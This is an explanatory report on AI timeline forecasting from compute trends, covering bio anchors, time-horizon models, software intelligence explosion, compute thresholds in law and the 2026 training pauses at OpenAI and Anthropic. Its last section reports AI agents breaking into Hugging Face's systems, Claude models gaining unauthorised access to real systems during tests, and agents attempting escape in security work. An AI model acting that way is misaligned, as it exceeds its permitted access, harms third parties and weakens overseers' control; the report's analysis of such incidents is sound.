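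Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount of compute. She projected that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. Together, these trends raise effective compute about 2.5× a year. This gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

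### How the inputs compare with what happened

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 blog post, compares Cotra's forecast with later data. According to the post, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, probably because she thought spending would rise faster before 2025 than after it. The actual rate was 10.7×, combining 3.6× growth in compute with a 3.0× gain from better methods.

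Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. She left out the growing length of training runs and expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work on it directly, as they can on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blog post's explanation for her underestimate is that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains.

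This error alone changed the forecast by about a decade. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor required 11 orders of magnitude more. If training compute grew 3.6× a year, developers would reach that level in 20 years, in 2040. If it grew 10.7× a year, they would reach it in under 11 years, in early 2031.

Training GPT-6 Astra probably took about 10²⁷ FLOP. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same training would have taken about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor's median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's. If methods have become ten times as efficient each year, it would have taken about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, which is above the genome anchor.

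### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, illustrates his objection with a forecast from 1988. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, when he expected human-level AI. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

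Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the compute available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available compute, but knowledge is hard to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much compute each level of it requires. He is confident that someone who understood intelligence well could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. If he is right and someone gains that understanding, compute-based forecasts would tend to be too late.

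Yudkowsky correctly identifies the weakest input to Cotra's forecast, but Moravec's failed forecast is only partial evidence against hers. Moravec compared the brain with the speed of a computer, while most of Cotra's estimates concern the much larger amount of compute needed for training. Yudkowsky also expected a change of approach that nobody could express as a gain in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had happened by 2026, and that progress had come from more compute and measurable improvements in method.

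Other critics accepted the approach but doubted the numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing and noted in passing how little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast prices fell and methods improved. A range of values for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more probability.

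Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date, which is a better use for it than predicting an exact one. Developers would eventually reach even the evolution anchor's amount of compute if growth continued, so someone who expects no transformative AI this century has to explain why growth would stop or why that much compute wouldn't be enough.

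### Why fast growth concentrates the probability

If a forecaster knows only that the compute needed lies somewhere within a wide range, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much of the range developers cover that year. For example, if it is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude above today's level, each order of magnitude has a 10% chance of containing it.

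If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, which gives a 12% chance of a breakthrough each year. If spending on chips stopped rising, compute might grow 1.7× a year. If progress in methods slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow 2.4× a year and the yearly chance would fall to 4%. The chance of a breakthrough would then be 59% during five fast years and 19% during the five slow years after them.

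The exact percentages depend on the range chosen, but the pattern holds for any broad range. This is why someone can think transformative AI is fairly likely by the early 2030s and also expect a lower chance in each year after that.

A breakthrough may depend on a new idea that would work on existing chips, rather than on more compute. Such a breakthrough is still more likely during the boom, because the money that buys chips also hires researchers. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown about 2.4× a year since late 2022, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), and that growth would probably slow along with spending. Researchers also proposed many of today's successful designs decades before they had the compute to make them work. The effect is weaker than for breakthroughs that depend directly on compute, because existing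 researchers would keep having ideas after the boom ended.

### A model of a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts AI models' time horizon, without guessing how much compute transformative AI needs. The time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

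Their first assumption is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods. F can be any smooth function. The second assumption is that better methods come from experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. The equation has no term for researchers because the model treats compute as the only bottleneck.

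Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, A speeds up or slows down until the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. From then on, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E, with growth rates measured in logarithms. A developer that splits its research compute in constant proportions increases C and E at the same rate, *g*. The growth rate of the horizon is then

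growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute, with methods unchanged. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, so the multiplier ε × (1 + λ/β) must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The researchers checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the training methods are nearly the same but the compute varies. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes for both families. They estimated ε at 0.454, so five times as much compute about doubles the horizon. The line flattened at the top, though less after they corrected for models that weren't compute-optimal. The check is fairly weak because most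 of the horizons came from benchmark scores rather than METR's own tasks.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. In these projections, spending follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast continues this slower growth after 2030.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years later |
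| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown starts. The last row uses a curve that flattens, as the results for Llama and Qwen suggested it might, and shows how sensitive the dates are to the shape of F.

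Adding researchers to the model only slightly weakens the link between compute growth and horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. If staff grows 2.3× a year, the rate Tadepalli cites for OpenAI since late 2022, the cut would be just under 40%.

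### Have horizons and compute kept pace?

The model predicts that horizon growth speeds up only when compute growth does. In METR's updated series, the horizon doubled every 196 days over all of 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023, which is growth of 6.9× a year. The 95% confidence intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, don't overlap.

Compute shows no similar jump. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year throughout. OpenAI's projected spending implies that its research compute grew only about 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, after allowing for better chips.

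The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, shows a similar change. If a given multiple of effective compute adds a fixed number of points, the best score should rise in a straight line when compute grows steadily. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Tadepalli cites a breakdown that attributes 0.30 units of yearly growth on a combined index of this kind to software and 0.27 to compute.

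The most likely cause is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and use much more compute for each answer. Whitfill and colleagues leave inference out of their compute figures, so their model does not account for this. A change in method can therefore raise the growth rate for at least a year or two without faster growth in research compute. That weakens the forecast of long delays, although developers may not find another improvement as large when compute growth slows.

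Neither measure is good enough to settle the question. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under test conditions, so few very long tasks have measured human times. Unlike much real work, the tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and involve little outside context. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is about ten times that long. The index's units are arbitrary, so a ten-point gain near the top may not be the same size as one near the bottom. Its results also depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and how many of them the best models have nearly finished.

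### Measuring progress in methods

The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. Tadepalli collects four estimates of this kind, shown in the first four rows below.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
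| Training compute for image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score in science, after removing hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Gains in old designs that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | None |
| Time horizon, after removing growth in compute | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's essay on progress in methods | 10× | 2–50× |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. Studies of pretraining leave out gains from reinforcement learning and other later training, while time horizons reflect them. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that range also reflects cheaper chips, lower profit margins and small models that developers trained for longer to make them cheaper to run.

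The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5× by dividing the horizon's growth rate by ε and subtracting the growth rate of training compute. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and compute grows 4.5× a year, the same calculation gives about 16× a year. Estimates near 10× are plausible for the period since reasoning models appeared, but 3× fits the longer record better.

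#### Methods that work only at scale

A third reason for the disagreement is that many improvements save more compute in larger training runs, as the transformer did in the experiment that Epoch AI cites. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6.

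Much of the measured progress in methods therefore came from applying them to ever larger training runs. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, most of the new methods would have looked unimpressive, and developers might not have adopted them.

But if compute stopped growing now, developers would keep the gains they already had. They would still be working at about 10²⁷ FLOP, where such methods are valuable, and could look for others that work well at that size. They would lose only the extra benefit that each new method gains from later, larger runs. The rate of 1.1× a year is therefore probably too pessimistic a forecast for a world with fixed compute.

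### Could software alone keep progress accelerating?

If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve methods fast enough to keep progress accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that this doesn't happen, and the delays they calculate would be irrelevant if it did.

In Tadepalli's model, it requires two things to rise fast enough: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems can do with a given number of chips. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks quickly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation.

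Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed one. For efficiency, it is

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

in logarithmic units, which correspond to growth of 2.5× and 2.4× a year. Every doubling of cumulative research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to pay for the next doubling.

The ratio for capability depends on more assumptions, though at 3.45 it appears to leave a comfortable margin. Tadepalli infers the automated share of research from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths. Under this approach, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He estimates the spread from only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

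When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Efficiency exceeded the threshold in 56% and capability in 85%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. His more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. The growth rate of efficiency also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all other inputs combined.

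The efficiency figure is an average in which the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, 1.1× a year, has a weight of one sixth. The ratio would be 1.26 without that estimate and about 0.1 with it alone, which is too low for an explosion in the model. Whether software could sustain the acceleration therefore depends heavily on how to treat methods that work only at scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that these algorithms make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. To show why, he imagines a developer that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the methods appear to have improved 3.3-fold.

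That figure includes a benefit from the larger training run. To remove it, the developer should test the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a quarter less than the first estimate.

Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows much less in that time than in a year. Measuring every three months instead of once a year would reduce the overstatement to about a quarter. He concludes that scale-dependent methods are probably not a serious obstacle.

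This may be right, but even a small correction matters when the ratio is so close to one. The yearly correction would lower Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.81, and the quarterly one would lower it to about 1.0. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, and Tadepalli's efficiency estimate relies mainly on the cost of running models, not training them, so these results can't settle the question. But they show that the answer could change with details outsiders can't see. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would help a great deal.

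The stronger argument against an explosion is that AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves experiments out and counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. He cites a study that used two reasonable versions of the same analysis to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. In one version, labour replaced compute easily, but in the other, which treated experiments at the largest scale as essential, it couldn't replace compute at all.

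Tadepalli's model also has features that make an explosion less likely. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks. If AI systems chose research directions better than any person, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. On the present evidence, a software explosion is a serious possibility, but forecasters shouldn't assume that it would cancel out a compute slowdown.

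### Current forecasts and their compute assumptions

Several later forecasts use Cotra's approach. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy extends it to AI that can do essentially any cognitive task. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his model and Epoch AI's GATE keep her method of estimating the compute needed and add the effect of AI speeding up research as it learns to do more research tasks. Davidson's median forecast was 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with effective compute growing 10.7× a year and got 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

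According to the blog post, 2030 matches current opinion, but this only weakly supports the corrected model because many people formed that opinion with the help of similar models and data. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a narrower milestone but state their compute assumptions more clearly, giving one date for the 2018–2025 trend and another for OpenAI's projections.

If Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is right and GPT-6 Astra's training was worth 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, developers have about 4.5 orders of magnitude to go from September 2026. Slower growth in compute would lengthen the time they need to get there.

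| Growth in training compute | Anchor reached if methods keep improving 3× a year | Anchor reached if methods slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Mid-2030 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.2× a year | Early 2031 | End of 2031 |
| 2.5× a year | Late 2031 | Mid-2033 |
| 1.7× a year | Early 2033 | Early 2038 |

These dates are no more reliable than the anchor. If the anchor is 100 times too low, the dates in the middle column become two to three years later. The two columns differ by less than a year at 3.2× growth but by five years at 1.7×, so the link between methods and compute matters most to forecasters who expect spending on chips to stall.

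## How the growth rate bears on competition, regulation and pauses

The growth rate of compute also determines how many months ahead a leading developer is, and how much it gives up by stopping. If two developers both grow fivefold a year, the one with twice as much training compute is about five months ahead, because the other needs that long to double. In general,

lead in months = 12 × log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

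A developer that stops for *d* days misses growth by a factor of *g*^(*d*/365), where *g* is the yearly growth factor. If growth is fivefold per year, a two-week stop misses a factor of 1.064, or about 6% growth.

| Growth per year | Lead from having 2× as much | Lead from having 10× as much | Growth missed in two weeks | Growth missed in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9 months | 30 months | 4% | 11% |
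| 5× | 5 months | 17 months | 6% | 20% |
| 15× (effective compute, if methods improve threefold) | 3 months | 10 months | 11% | 37% |

The table assumes that compute grows smoothly and that both developers grow at the same rate. In practice, large training runs start months apart, so a two-week halt between runs may have almost no effect. A two-week halt in the middle of a 90-day run with a fixed end date would reduce the run's compute by 16%. If the developer can move the end date, the run finishes later with the same compute, and new chips may arrive during the halt.

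When compute grows more slowly, the same advantage in compute gives a developer a longer lead. If growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a developer with twice its rival's compute would be nine months ahead instead of five. At present, leads seem to be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At fivefold growth, a three-month lead means having only 1.5 times as much compute.

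### Can small budgets catch up?

Fast growth in training compute could concentrate power because it is expensive. If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a developer has to multiply its spending by 3.6 each year to increase its training compute fivefold. At that rate, a company that spent $10 million on its largest training run would spend about $5.8 billion on one five years later. Few companies can raise that much, and those that can may pull further ahead, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share of the world's AI compute in this way.

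Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will catch up anyway. They compare a leader that keeps raising its spending with a follower that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both start with the same budget, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP, and both have a loss of

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute. The follower's effective compute grows 3.9× a year, because chips improve 1.4-fold and methods 2.8-fold. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Their formula gives these results:

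| Years | Leader's spending ÷ follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years. By then the leader has removed most of its reducible loss and has little left to gain, while the follower still benefits from better chips and methods. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, the gap would take about ten years to peak. The leader's spending in the last row is impossible in practice, since it would roughly equal the world's annual output. But Gundlach and colleagues find the gap hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

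Whether the follower has caught up depends on how loss relates to ability. The loss gap after ten years is still more than three times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores differed by 7 points. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 30 after ten years. Thirty tokens is roughly one sentence, so the models would be harder to tell apart but far from identical.

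Other measures of ability don't converge. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that five times as much compute about doubles a model's time horizon. If that relationship holds, the leader's horizon grows 1.8 times as fast as the follower's every year, as long as the leader keeps raising its spending.

The argument also assumes that the follower gets every improvement in methods, which requires leaders to publish their methods or rivals to rediscover them quickly. Even published methods may help little in a $1,000 run. In experiments on older designs, gains that don't depend on scale came to only about 1.1× a year. If the follower's methods improved that slowly, the gap after ten years would be 0.42, almost five times as large as in the table.

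Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their formula describes how well models predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which let a model learn things that aren't in the text. Small differences can also decide a contest. In the video games that Zheng and colleagues studied, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute would win about 80% of games, and an advantage like that would be large in cyberattack and defence. The leader also keeps its advantage longer on long tasks, such as those that require five correct answers in a row, than on single questions.

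The evidence they collected is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use came closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But in a comparison by parameter count, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Falling prices help people use good models only if someone else trains them and is willing to sell access.

The paper is more convincing about how long any particular ability stays exclusive. On its growth rates, a follower with a fixed budget matches the leader's *current* model after

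years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(3.9)

This delay is 3.4 years for a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget and 6.8 years for one with a ten-thousandth. Doubling the leader's spending adds only six months. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few organisations while those organisations work out safety procedures. During this time, a small group can also accumulate power. Afterwards, many people could have access to the model's capabilities, including help with designing biological weapons.

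### Open-weight models and chip export controls

Open-weight models test how closely developers with less compute can follow the leaders. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its Capabilities Index. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. He runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers, and the two estimates cover different groups of models, but both put the usual lag at a year or less.

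The lag in compute is much longer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained with less than half the compute estimated for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much as V4-Pro. If DeepSeek needed as much compute as US companies to reach a given level of ability, a US lead of 6 to 12 months would correspond to only 2.2 to 5 times as much compute. Better methods, better data and learning from other companies' models presumably account for the rest of the gap.

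This supports Gundlach and colleagues in part, since a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute can stay fairly close to them. But DeepSeek's budget is far larger than the follower's in their paper. At the chip prices Denain and Wu assume, pretraining V4-Pro would cost $12 million to $54 million, at least 12,000 times that follower's budget. A company that relies on leaders' published methods or on text from their models also has to wait for those methods or models to come out.

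The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the original rules. The restrictions probably contributed to the gap in compute between American and Chinese developers, but it's hard to say how much, because Chinese developers also had less money. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly 20 to 35 times as much on research and development compute as Z.ai or MiniMax spent in a year.

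Controls like these widen the gap in compute faster when compute is growing rapidly. If they held the growth of Chinese developers' compute to 2.5× a year while US developers' compute grew 5× a year, the ratio between the two would double every year. The effect on models' abilities is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that restricting total compute will be enough to stop advanced abilities from spreading, and the short lag so far is consistent with that. It doesn't show that the controls have failed, though, because nobody knows how Chinese models would have performed with unrestricted access to chips. Controls also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, which rankings of models by quality don't measure.

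### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

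Among models released up to mid-2025, Epoch AI has identified 33 above the European threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 have published estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, though GPT-6 Astra almost certainly exceeds that level too. The true number is probably higher, because most leading developers no longer disclose enough for an estimate.

Even this short list is uncertain. Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 are on opposite sides of California's threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, comes from a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so that model could also be on either side.

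Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how fast the number of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow. It first estimates the size of the largest training run each year, then assumes that the other models are distributed below it as they have been in the past. The median scenario continues the trends in investment and in the number of models released, with the largest run growing 4.6× a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation.

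| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only notable models, and they count a base model and everything built on it as one. Grok 3 and Grok 4 may count as one model, since Musk says they share a base. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. Epoch AI's count also misses many models far below the frontier. At 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models but classed only 156 as notable.

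Published estimates can't yet confirm the projection of 30 models by the start of 2027. On their own, the few known models fit the conservative scenario better, but the missing data from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could easily account for the difference.

### How a fixed threshold ages

The European threshold is about half the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is roughly estimated at 60 to 180 times the European threshold and 6 to 18 times California's. Lawmakers would have had to raise the European threshold about fivefold every year to keep it at half the compute of the largest training runs. Without those increases, it covers more and more models that are far from the frontier.

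Better methods cause the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after about two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵. A threshold meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall at the same rate. Raising the threshold to keep the list of models short would instead leave out more of the models with that ability.

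DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining compute is 3% below the European threshold, though it is a much better model than GPT-4, which was above the threshold. Post-training probably took DeepSeek-V4-Pro over it, since post-training added about 18% to the compute of DeepSeek's V3. But a slightly more efficient model of the same quality would stay below the threshold.

Distillation makes training compute harder to count, because the large model's compute doesn't appear in the small model's training run. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data toward the total, which captures some of it, but a developer who learns from a competitor's model may not know how much compute that model took. Extra compute at inference also lets a model do harder tasks after release without changing its training total.

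Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is useful because a developer knows it before training starts. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, whereas a test of ability needs a model that already exists. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. At Denain and Wu's prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $120 million to $560 million. Estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but this affects outsiders, not a developer that has to report its own total.

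They also see the threshold as a first filter for deciding who gets a closer look, not which models are dangerous. The AI Act is designed this way. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. This flexibility answers most of the objections if officials act quickly. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs become 25 times larger during a two-year delay in updating the threshold.

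#### Revenue and tests of ability

California uses a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, apply only to frontier developers that, together with affiliated companies, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A revenue threshold doesn't become outdated when methods improve, and it keeps the burden on companies that can afford it. But it could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before earning much revenue, or a developer that gives its models away.

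Amodei's latest proposal for a federal law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article reports that he leaves a regulator to set the threshold, without specifying an amount of compute or level of ability, so smaller companies and open-weight developers can't yet tell whether the law would cover them.

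OpenAI has suggested perplexity as one measure of a model's capability. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.974 gives a perplexity of 7.2. In the earlier Chinchilla example, five times as much compute would lower it to 6.9. Better methods also lower perplexity, so they wouldn't make it outdated as they do a FLOP count. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity also reflects little of what a model gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, the sources of much recent progress.

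### Caps on compute and stored-up hardware

Some proposals would limit growth. Amodei suggests that a law could restrict the compute companies use to make models more capable, or could ban training and deployment beyond certain levels of ability until the developer has suitable safeguards. He prefers the second. OpenAI similarly proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve.

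Amodei would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. For an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. These rules would slow progress in methods more than growth in compute, so calculations based on fivefold growth understate their effect if AI systems are doing much of the research.

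The main objection to a cap on training compute is that chips and better methods could accumulate while it lasts. Suppose a law limited training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP for two years, while the supply of chips grew 2.5× a year and methods became three times as efficient each year. Models would still improve during the cap, because by the end a run could achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. When the cap ended, developers could start runs about six times as large, and would soon catch up to where they would have been without it.

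Whitfill and colleagues estimate that six times as much compute would lengthen a model's time horizon about 2.3-fold. At the rates METR has measured, that is five to eight months of progress in a single step. The jump would be serious but not instant, because the larger training run would itself take months.

The reply is that progress in methods needs compute for experiments, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. If methods improved only twofold a year under the cap and the stock of chips grew only 1.7× a year, effective compute after two years would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the cap, a lasting delay of about nine months. The jump when the cap ended would also be smaller, because developers could start runs only about three times as large.

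The effect of a cap on training compute depends on what it covers. Final training runs use a small share of research compute, so a limit on those runs alone would leave most research untouched. A limit on all research compute would slow progress on methods more, but a regulator would have to distinguish chips running experiments from chips serving customers. The chips serving customers could also be used for training once the cap ended. The risk from hardware accumulated during a cap is therefore greatest if the cap is long and covers only large training runs, and very small for a pause of a few weeks.

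### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted in 2026

The pauses of 2026 were much narrower than a general halt to AI development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause came after OpenAI found that agents in one of its security tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued.

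Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar pause. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic spent several weeks without using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

| Company and time | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
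| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | The large run restarted on 28 August; some small experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments, for several weeks; outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other training | Most reinforcement learning and the outside tests had resumed by 31 August; some environments were still on hold |
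| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Security work, including attempts by agents to escape | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Still in force in early December, with a restart in January at the earliest |

OpenAI's summer pause did not stop it from releasing a new model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released the first version six days later, Axios reported. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that both companies' pauses were much narrower and shorter than the halt that the campaign group PauseAI wants. Both companies stopped the parts of their work that they couldn't trust, and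 the author thinks Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was plausibly much more expensive than its pause in testing.

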